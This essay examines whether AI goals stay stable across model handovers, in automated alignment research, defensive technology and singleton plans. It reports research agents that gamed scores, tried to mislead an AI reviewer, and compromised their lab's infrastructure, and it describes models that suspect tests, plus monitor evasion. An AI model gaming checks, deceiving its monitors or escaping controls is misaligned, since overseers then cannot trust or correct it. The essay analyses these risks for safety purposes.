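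In the part of the study closest to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used those same audits to choose the best set, so the 65% is probably slightly inflated.

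### How much research can AI do unaided?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days' worth of work for every day worked by a person. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

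Over the previous six months, people had helped the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that by October the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

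These figures cover AI research in general, so they are weak evidence about alignment research in particular. The same agents can speed up both, but OpenAI warned that it could not assume safety would keep pace. In August, the agents still did very little high-level planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue. So for now, an agent with bad goals would be working on projects that people had chosen, which limits the harm it could do through research.

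### Good behaviour and good goals

Both of Anthropic's experiments used problems whose results a computer could score. The experiments are good evidence that AI can do a lot of useful alignment research of this kind very cheaply. The agents in the August study cost about $4 an hour, whereas the human researchers received $150.

Judging a successor's goals is harder, because a system can behave well for more than one reason. Suppose Sonnet 5's training examples taught Opus 4.8 to turn down chances to gain power. Opus 4.8 might have lost the goal of gaining power, or it might have learned to recognise situations typical of audits. Either change would raise its score. Chen and colleagues rejected any training set that made the model noticeably more likely to suspect a test. This precaution was sensible, but it could not remove suspicions the model already had, and recent models often suspect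 they are being tested.

Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive a long period of further training on other tasks. That would be one of the most useful tests of goal stability, since developers normally keep training models to make them more capable. Another would be to hide a harmful goal in a model and see whether automated researchers could find it, much as OpenAI's team planned to do in 2023. Researchers could also have the agents predict how a new model would behave in situations unlike any in its training, and then check the predictions.

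The April experiment is less directly relevant. If weak-to-strong supervision worked reliably, people could use it to train AI systems on problems that nobody knows how to score, which might include judging other systems' goals. But the student in that experiment had no reason to mislead its teacher. A student trying to look aligned would be a much harder case.

### The arithmetic of handovers

Suppose each handover has a 99% chance of passing on the right goals, and a failure is permanent unless it is repaired before the next handover. Without repairs, the chance that the goals survive 50 handovers is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If people or AI systems catch and repair 90% of the failures in time, the risk at each handover falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of surviving all 50 rises to about 95%. A second check that independently catches 90% of what the first missed would raise it to about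 99.5%.

| Checking at each handover | Goals survive 50 handovers | Goals survive 500 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.7% |
| One check that catches 90% of failures | 95% | 61% |
| Two independent checks that each catch 90% | 99.5% | 95% |

With one check, the goals are as likely to survive 500 handovers as 50 without one. Checking therefore delays the likely loss of the goals, but a fixed risk at every handover still adds up. Nobody knows the real risk or how many handovers there will be. At four a year, 50 handovers would take more than 12 years, but they could happen much faster if AI systems did most of the research.

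The risk can also change from one handover to the next. Supporters of the plan hope that each generation will be better at alignment than the last. If the risk started at 1% and halved with every handover, the chance that all of them succeed would stay at about 98%, however many there were. But each generation also has a more capable system to align. If the risk started at 1% and grew by a twentieth with every handover, the chance that 50 in a row succeed would be only about 12%. So the plan depends less on how well the first handover goes than on whether alignment research improves faster than the problem gets harder.

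Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each one needed only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues worry that more dangerous failures may appear only when an AI system has been working for days, so studying them would take many long and expensive runs. This may slow progress in capability less, because it is usually easier to tell whether a system has become more capable.

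### Can each generation repair the last?

The calculation above treats any failure that gets past the checks as permanent. Supporters could reply that this is too pessimistic, because a later generation might notice the problem and correct it. Goals would not have to be perfectly stable as long as someone kept restoring them. Suppose 1% of handovers introduce a fault, and each faulty generation has a 50% chance of being repaired at the next handover. In the long run, about 98% of generations would have the right goals.

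This should work well for faults that are easy to see. A mildly sycophantic system can still help measure sycophancy and train it out of its successor, and the August study suggests that AI systems are already good at work like this. People can also step in when they see a fault.

Repair works less well when the checkers share weaknesses. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but if they always miss the same failures, the second check adds nothing. Independence may be hard to achieve when every checker comes from the same model family. In the August study, for example, Claude models did the research, watched for cheating and ran the Petri audits.

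The agents in that study also tended to propose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique, and on power seeking, 95% belonged to one family of methods. This does not prove that they would overlook the same dangers. On two problems, most of the agents switched to a different approach when it scored better, so a clear score could correct a shared habit. The agents would lack that correction if they were judging a successor's goals without a score to reveal their mistakes.

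In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different starting direction, which kept the agents from crowding into a few approaches and improved the results. A similar step in the August study made no difference. For more independent checks, a developer could use people, models from another company, or older models that it has studied for longer. Older models may have trouble understanding a much more capable successor, though, and models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text.

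Hidden faults are the hardest to repair, because a system with bad goals may try to pass them on. Carlsmith points out that rogue AI systems would probably have to solve the alignment problem at some point, since they would want their successors to share their goals. A misaligned system might therefore do excellent alignment research and use the results to give its successors the same goals, so the quality of its research would not be evidence that its goals were good.

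The cheating in the August study was usually easy to see. Another Claude model read the agents' written reasoning and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden method. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tended to reveal its intentions in its reasoning. But Anthropic warned that future models might not. Monitors like this could also become less reliable if developers trained models against them, as in the earlier toy model of a detector.

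If a tenth of failures were hidden in this way and the chain repaired all the others, the goals would again have about a 95% chance of surviving 50 handovers. More checks of the same kind would not raise that chance. A new kind of check might, and so might a way to make hidden goals visible, which is why deliberately misaligned models are useful for testing.

### Will developers keep paying for the checks?

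A check only helps if the developer acts on the result. Suppose evaluators catch 90% of failures, but the developer is in a close race and delays its next model to repair only half of those. It then repairs 45% of all failures, and the chance that the goals survive 50 handovers is about 76%, compared with 95% if it repaired every failure the evaluators caught.

The plan therefore depends on the developer keeping its own goals, or at least continuing to act on them. OpenAI's first attempt at the plan, the Superalignment team, was meant to run for four years. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year into the programme. OpenAI and Anthropic have since loosened some of their safety commitments in ways that take competitors' behaviour into account.

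OpenAI's response to an emergency in the summer of 2026 was more reassuring. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a system it used for training. It paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, most of the computing power it spent on experiments with models of that class went towards testing safety and security improvements.

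It can be hard to keep resources on safety. On August 7, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its most advanced model, because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally flow to other uses when new controls are introduced. Some of those uses may have been valuable for safety, but a company that slows one model does not automatically put more resources into checking it, because other teams always want the same chips.

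OpenAI's leaders have said publicly that the company may need help to slow down. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the subject in September. He believes no company has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*), and he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any leading model before continuing its reinforcement learning. Such a rule would help protect the time for checking, provided it also applied to rivals.

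Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. Automated research reduces how much time developers need to gain by slowing down, but he still considers restraint extremely important. Even a perfectly aligned automated researcher would be of little use if its developer gave it too few chips or ignored what it found.

### Applying the test

How long the AI systems' goals must stay stable depends on whether people can still overrule the systems. As long as people understand the research well enough to reject a bad successor and return to an earlier model, the goals need to hold only from one check to the next. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe. After hand-off, the goals would have to last through every later generation, or the systems would have to repair one another without human help. The developer's commitment must last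 until hand-off. Competition may distort the decision to hand off more than any other, because having people check everything slows the research.

The plan doesn't remove competition. A developer using it has to keep up with its rivals while running checks at every handover. As the earlier example of the two lineages showed, a small repeated disadvantage can eventually matter much more than a large one-time disadvantage. Automation makes the checks easier to sustain because AI researchers cost so little, but it also helps rivals who skip them. The plan is therefore safest when a developer has a comfortable lead or when every developer has to run the checks.

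Using AI to do alignment research does not require different developers to share the same values, since each can align its systems with its own goals. But if several developers build very capable AI, the world's safety may depend on all of them preserving those goals each time one AI system hands over to the next. If five developers each had a 95% chance of getting through 50 handovers, and their failures were independent, the chance that all five succeeded would be about 77%.

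## Does speeding up defensive technology depend on stable goals?

A developer's failure at alignment would matter less if one misaligned system could do only limited damage. Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, tries to limit the damage by making people harder to attack. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, who proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Buterin argued that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI differs enough from other technologies to need unusual care. He wanted people to choose which technologies to speed up, since the pursuit of profit won't reliably favour protective ones.

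Buterin also complained that too many plans to save the world give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best, in a passage of the essay quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. The "d" in d/acc can therefore stand for "decentralised" as well as "defensive", since people who can protect themselves have less need to trust whoever is most powerful. Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) adds "democratic".

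### Protection from disease, hacking and persuasion

Buterin's most detailed account of these defences is *My response to AI 2027* (2025). AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI system called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI astonishing powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

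Buterin proposes fighting disease by cleaning indoor air with filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light. He also wants tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, sensors that detect unknown viruses, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, early warnings by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. This is slightly optimistic, because a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a tenfold reduction would not stop it without vaccination. But defences can be useful without being perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk that position on an attack that could partly fail.

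In cybersecurity, Buterin expects attackers to do well at first and defenders to win in the end. If only one attacker has a superb tool for finding flaws, that attacker will find many. Once everyone has the tool, developers can run it on their own code before release and leave attackers little to find. Suppose developers repair 10% of a system's flaws each month while new code adds 200. The number of flaws will settle at about 2,000, or about 200 if checks before release cut the new flaws to 20 a month. Buterin expects ordinary apps to stay buggy, because companies will use better tools to write more code, but he thinks people can secure the systems that keep them alive.

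Buterin's defence against persuasion is an AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person, and warns of scams and manipulation. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Buterin thinks such an assistant could work even if it were somewhat less capable than the AI trying to persuade its user, because the user and the assistant would be working together. Giving good assistants to politicians, civil servants and programmers might be enough in the short run.

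These defences work only if many local authorities control physical security and the leading AI cannot hack them all at once or talk people out of defending themselves. Buterin also accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. He therefore supports slowing down superintelligence as well as building defences, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware. According to ChainCatcher's 2025 summary of *d/acc: one year later*, he proposed legal liability for those who build and use AI, and a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%.

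### How cheap must defence be?

Suppose it takes k units of defence to match each unit of attack. If a group holds a share s of the world's resources, then everyone else together holds 1 − s. The group can resist all of them if s is at least k(1 − s), or equivalently if

s/(1 − s) ≥ k.

The group needs a third of the world's resources if k is 0.5, and three quarters if k is 3. The table also shows what fraction a group with half of the world's resources must spend on defence if its rivals spend all of theirs on attack.

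| Defence needed per unit of attack (k) | Smallest safe share of the world's resources | Spending on defence by a group with half of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | Cannot be safe |

d/acc seems to need so little goal stability because the inequality doesn't include anyone's motives. A group that satisfies it is safe from its enemies and from friends whose goals change later. When defence takes fewer resources, the group also has more left for what it values. With k at 0.5, a group with half of everything might survive but have to give up half of what it wanted to do.

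The requirement is much harder for small groups to meet. If ten equal groups are each to be safe from the other nine combined, k must be no more than one ninth. A country with 1% of the world's resources needs a k of about 0.01 to be safe from everyone else combined. To be safe from a single rival with 20%, it still needs a k of 0.05, meaning that defence takes one twentieth of the resources that attack does. Most countries would want allies long before technology gave them an advantage that large, and an alliance depends on the allies' goals.

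Real attackers can also choose among many kinds of attack, each with its own k, so a city with excellent protection from viruses is still vulnerable if its power grid is easy to hack.

### Losing without being conquered

The inequality guarantees lasting safety only if k stays low as technology changes, groups actually fund their defences, and a group's share cannot fall in other ways. Better defences do little to meet this last condition.

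A group can lose share by growing more slowly than its rival. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, k is 0.5, and one group's resources grow 2% a year faster than the other's. After 35 years, the slower group will have half as much as its rival and will need to put all its resources into defence to stay safe. If defence took only a fifth of the resources (k = 0.1), the slower group would reach that point after about 116 years. The extra 81 years could be very valuable, but the group's share would still keep shrinking.

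Trade can have a similar effect. A town that no army can enter might still sell its land to a richer neighbour, one field at a time. Each sale could be voluntary and benefit the seller, yet the townspeople could end up with little say over the valley. Economic competition could likewise reduce human influence over the future, even if no AI system attacks anyone.

Persuasion is harder to classify. A loyal assistant can flag a fake bank message, but good arguments, attractive examples and convenience also change people's goals. An assistant that blocked all of these would keep its user's goals stable by preventing the user from learning, but if it let them through, whoever made the most appealing offers could gradually change those goals.

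How much falling behind others matters to a group depends on what the group wants. A religious community that wants only to live by its own rules on its own land can still have what it values if its share of world wealth falls to almost nothing. A group that wants most of the galaxy to contain happy people will fail if others settle the galaxy first, even if nobody invades its territory.

Buterin gives one reason to think easier defence could improve goals as well as protect them. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that island powers that travel by sea tend to value freedom, democracy and trade, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. If he is right, easier defence would reduce the rewards for aggression and let gentler societies survive. The historical pattern is inconsistent, though, since Britain was hard to invade and still conquered a large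 part of the world.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Cybersecurity is a good test of whether k stays low and whether defenders pay, because attackers and defenders both now use AI. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets companies and open-source developers use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and lists its results in a public ledger.

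The security firm VulnCheck found that flaws were being discovered much faster than they were being fixed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger's total rose from 26,153 findings on 8 September to 37,966 on 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217.

These figures make repair look worse than it is. Most of the findings are candidates that no outside reviewer has checked (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid*, 2026). The 217 repairs are still only about 4% of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Cornelißen adds in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published flaws that Anthropic had found, about twice the number the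 ledger marks as fixed. The ledger probably misses many repairs, but nobody outside the project can tell how many.

There are too few people to check and fix flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects that want them. VulnCheck objects that this passes the checking on to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed the other nine.

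This backlog could build up without any change in people's goals. Maintainers still want secure software, but AI has given them far more to do, and most of the people who benefit from their work don't pay for it. *Cyber chief* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly criticises organisations that buy "tech on the cheap" and leave old weaknesses in place. A company that skimps on security saves money every year, and a break-in may never happen or may mostly hurt its customers.

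Defenders with enough staff have done much better. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. The head of the NCSC said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. This fits Buterin's prediction, but only for maintained software.

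### Network attacks without defenders

The balance between attack and a fixed set of defences can shift within months. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly protected company network. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

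*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs but typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

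The attackers had several advantages. AISI had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. An alert team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. A defender could also have run the same model first for $168 and then closed the routes it found. The test therefore provides little evidence about k when both sides use AI, but it suggests that an organisation must keep updating even good defences.

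Defenders may also not yet be able to use AI as freely as attackers can, as the NCSC's David Chismon warns in Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). A hospital that lets an AI agent change its network risks shutting down equipment that patients need, whereas a criminal doesn't have to worry about causing such damage.

In September, software makers were releasing patches at record rates and experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses rather than new ones. VulnCheck likewise found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. So far, the main problem seems to be organisations that have not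 adopted existing protections. This is evidence against the assumption that defenders will keep investing in protection, but it does not show that defence is technically hopeless.

### Should everyone have powerful AI?

If defenders need AI, one answer is to give it to as many of them as possible. The technologist and science fiction author Ramez Naam defends this view in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He argues that wide access lets people secure their own systems, and that concentrated power is the greatest danger. He prefers several competing companies to one, and would like open models, which anyone can download and run, to add to the competition. He also wants people to have AI systems from different developers check one another.

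Naam grew up hearing his family's stories of life under dictatorship in Egypt, and he argues that the proposed remedies for misuse could lead to totalitarianism. Like Buterin, he does not want everyone's safety to depend on the goals of one powerful group. Buterin is more cautious about AI progress, however. He wants technology to spread so that nobody gets too far ahead, but he does not think making a model open justifies building more powerful AI faster.

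The obvious objection is that wide access also helps attackers. The NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a large AISI hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The best open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones at attacking the weaker of AISI's two networks. If that gap persists, defenders with early access to the best models will have about seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a similarly capable model. That might be enough time for well-staffed software companies but not for volunteers with a long backlog.

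Wide access also increases the number of people who could attempt something catastrophic. Suppose 10,000 groups have an AI capable of helping with such an attack, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in any year. On average there will be one attempt a year, and if defences stop 99% of attempts, one will succeed about every hundred years. If a million equally dangerous groups have the same AI, about one attempt will succeed every year. Defences would have to stop 99.99% of attempts to bring the rate back to one every hundred years.

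Naam's argument is fairly strong for ordinary crime, because society can absorb many successful attacks while it improves its defences. It is much weaker for attacks that could kill millions of people. Naam seems to recognise this, since he says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, shares Naam's worry about concentrated power but argues that spreading AI widely increases catastrophic risks from competition. He also doubts that everyone will automatically get a powerful AI of their own. Whoever controls superintelligence would first have to let power spread. If so, spreading AI widely would at first depend on the goals of a few developers and governments, even if it later made everyone less dependent on them.

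### Whose goals still have to hold?

d/acc depends on defenders being willing to keep spending money on protection, even after long periods without an attack, but it does not require attackers' goals to be stable or good. Defenders may find this hard when rivals spend less and look more efficient. Governments can help by requiring basic protections or paying for those that benefit everyone, but then the plan depends on them continuing to do so.

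AI systems would probably design many of the defences, so their goals matter. A group of misaligned systems could supply air sensors designed to miss a particular virus, or security software with a backdoor. People can reduce this danger by choosing defences they can check without trusting the designer. For example, they can measure how well a filter cleans air, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. An AI assistant that protects its user from manipulation is much harder to check, and it would have to stay loyal through every update.

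These commitments have to last as long as dangerous rivals exist, because each new technology can change k. Engineers a century from now would still need to favour protective inventions over more profitable or aggressive ones. Buterin hopes to build a culture that supports this, but a culture is a set of goals that competition could weaken.

A strong defensive advantage is one of Assadi's three conditions for escaping competitive pressure, and d/acc tries to build one while the competition continues. One of d/acc's main attractions is that it does not require different groups to share values.

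Technology that makes defence easier protects bad goals as well as good ones. A dictatorship that nobody can invade or hack may last a very long time, particularly if the same technology protects it from its own citizens. If defence becomes easy only after one company or state controls most of the world's computing power, the technology will help that company or state keep control.

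## Do plans for one dominant power escape the problem?

Defensive technology is meant to make rivals less dangerous without removing them. Plans for a dominant power would remove the rivals, either permanently or for long enough to stop the first dangerous AI systems. Without rivals, a power could keep goals that would be a handicap in competition. But if its goals were bad, or went bad later, nobody outside could correct it.

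### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom based his 2004 case for a singleton on two imagined futures. Both contain uploads, digital minds made by scanning human brains in detail and simulating them on computers.

In the first future, uploads gradually hand over their own thinking to specialists. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Later it rents modules for language and for decisions about its own life. Modules that follow a common standard work better together, so standard parts gradually replace whole minds. More efficient uploads outcompete those that insist on doing everything themselves. The resulting society, which Bostrom calls "uninhabited", might be very rich and clever but contain nobody who is conscious.

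In the second future, the workers stay conscious but do nothing but work. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help digital workers. The most successful worker might spend its whole existence trying to raise some measure of output in the eighth decimal place.

Like Dafoe, Bostrom doubts that the prosperity of the last two centuries will necessarily continue. He points out that incomes rose because economies grew faster than populations, partly because people reproduce slowly and many want few children. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. But uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and if nobody limited copying, their numbers could grow until the average upload earned barely enough to keep running. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income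 would soon go bankrupt.

Play and art might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts this, because digital minds may not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Showing off can also take forms that are worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of wealth.

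Bostrom argues that past progress gives little reason to rule out either future, though he does not claim that either is likely. The first future requires human-like minds to be inefficient and their replacements to be unconscious, and nobody knows whether either condition holds.

### Why only a singleton could prevent them

A society could try to stop such agents from arising. Error correction could prevent copying mistakes, but agents also change as they learn, grow up or add new abilities. Preventing every dangerous change might require a ban on experiments and social reform, and Bostrom thinks such an unchanging world would itself be bad. The effort would also come too late, because some people alive today would willingly give up leisure and make many copies of themselves.

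Bostrom therefore prefers to use taxes and subsidies to change which agents succeed. Suppose agents that only work increase their wealth by 10% a year, while agents that also enjoy life increase theirs by 8%. If the two groups start equally rich, the second group's share of the wealth falls to about 14% after 100 years. A yearly tax of 1% of the first group's wealth, paid to the second, would let both grow by 9% and keep their shares equal.

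Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people could protect what they value with their own money, without a tax. The more productive agents might steal from the others or win favourable treatment from governments. The others' values might change over time. And if a million people all want joyful beings to exist in the distant future, each may leave the rest to pay for it.

A single country with this tax would grow by 9% a year, while a rival populated only by workers would grow by 10%. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could keep such a policy for long. A war between coalitions might eventually produce a singleton, if advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, but he would prefer that one form without a war.

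Bostrom's conclusion is less drastic than it first sounds, because he defines a singleton broadly. It could be a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, but also a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. Much of what Assadi calls strong coordination would therefore count. Bostrom's argument supports worldwide control over some kinds of competition, but not giving that control to whoever wins a race.

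### A single act instead of permanent rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, has argued for a more limited plan in which the first team to build AGI uses it for a "pivotal act" that stops other teams from destroying the world soon afterwards. His best-known example is melting all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

The *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is strict to stop researchers from claiming that any useful work on AI helps to save the world. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Curing cancer would be wonderful but not pivotal, because the dealing would continue with the same aces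 in the deck. A card that raised the red share of the aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, even though the dealing would continue.

One of Arbital's examples of a pivotal act is for an AI to upload 50 researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them about 192 years to work on alignment in one week. The AI would not have to govern anyone or decide what a good future looks like. An AI that performs one task might be much safer to build than one with lasting authority, which is the main attraction of a pivotal act. Arbital concedes that finding such a task is hard, because most useful ones require general intelligence, and doing them safely may require a detailed understanding of what people value.

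A pivotal act may have to be repeated. If people could rebuild the melted chips and their factories in five years, stopping dangerous AI for a century would take 20 such acts. Even if each had a 99% chance of going as intended, the chance that all 20 did would be only about 82%. The team might instead watch every chip factory continuously, but it would then be running a kind of world government. The act can remain limited only if people use the extra time to make further acts unnecessary, for example by solving alignment.

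### The harm of intending one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that a plan for a pivotal act does harm before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. Other developers would fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, so they would hurry to build AGI first. The institution would also have to hire people willing to attack other companies' property, who may be the wrong people to trust with so much power.

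In the discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, one commenter replied that the important question is whether aiming for a pivotal act helps or harms on balance. The answer depends on how dangerous the world would otherwise be. For example, planning an act might speed up the race and add ten percentage points to the risk of disaster, but give a one in four chance of removing the risk entirely. A 20% risk without the plan would then rise to 22.5%, while an 80% risk would fall to 67.5%.

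In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes instead that many people and institutions change the world's course together, in smaller steps. For example, they could make the internet far more secure and add a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable equipment running rogue AI. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked who would control these devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's proposal seemed milder only because it was vague.

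Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, added that a cautious project can avoid doing harm and still leave everyone in danger. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator prevented harm from faulty tests by banning testing, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Bensinger expects careful AGI projects to already be slower than careless ones, so extra steps could use up the little time they have.

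The researcher Jan Kulveit thought a planned pivotal act had perhaps a 2–5% chance of being the solution. He complained that the idea draws attention away from small changes that could add up, such as getting a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. He and supporters of pivotal acts disagree partly about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Small changes have little time to add up if one system can go from useful to unstoppable within months.

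Critch's objection is strongest when several developers are close together and know about one another's plans. Hiding the plan would reduce rivals' fear, but it would prevent outsiders from checking what the team meant to do with its power.

### How a regime could keep its goals

Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and officials misread old laws. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could overcome these obstacles to lasting rule. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

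1. A dominant power writes a constitution and aligns an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. The power gives this AGI the means of enforcement. For example, it could make all military and police robots obey the constitution and watch for attempts to build robots that do not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
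4. As the enforcing systems learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have the original goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to a US Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

A dominant regime can use this method much more easily, because no rival's progress forces it to adopt a new model. It can wait until it understands the model, or never adopt it.

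The checks could still fail, because the original AGI may have trouble understanding a far more capable system and may have no clear answer to questions its makers never imagined. Bostrom suggests raising the standard of verification as technology improves, so that the chance of disloyalty approaches zero. He also suggests that an agent could make a "safety pact" before changing itself, giving a trusted copy the power to undo any changes the agent would not have approved beforehand. But if the original's goals had a subtle flaw, later systems could share the flaw and still pass every comparison with the original.

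Advanced technology could also keep the goals of rulers and citizens from changing. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the government, police and army with copies of it. A future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens if it could design them to support the regime. In a freer society, a religious zealot might alter their own mind so that no evidence could weaken their faith.

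A singleton produces lock-in only if its values also stay the same, under a definition by Riedel that *What is lock-in?* reports. A world dictator might give up power or adopt different values. Lock-in can also happen while governments change, as long as all powerful actors keep choosing their values from the same narrow set.

Individual countries could use the same four steps within their borders. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would then continue among several immortal regimes with conflicting values. Bostrom's argument about local powers suggests it would, unless the regimes were easy to defend or used AI systems to enforce treaties between them.

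### Getting to the top

Whoever becomes dominant must first win the race with their goals intact. Those goals may be hardest to keep during the race, because competition can make careful projects less careful or replace them. MacAskill also thinks people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

The short duration of a pivotal act is misleading for the same reason. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of losing its goals in each year of a five-year race, then a 1% chance in the year it performs the act. It would have about a 77% chance of keeping its original goals to the end, and nearly all the risk would come before the act.

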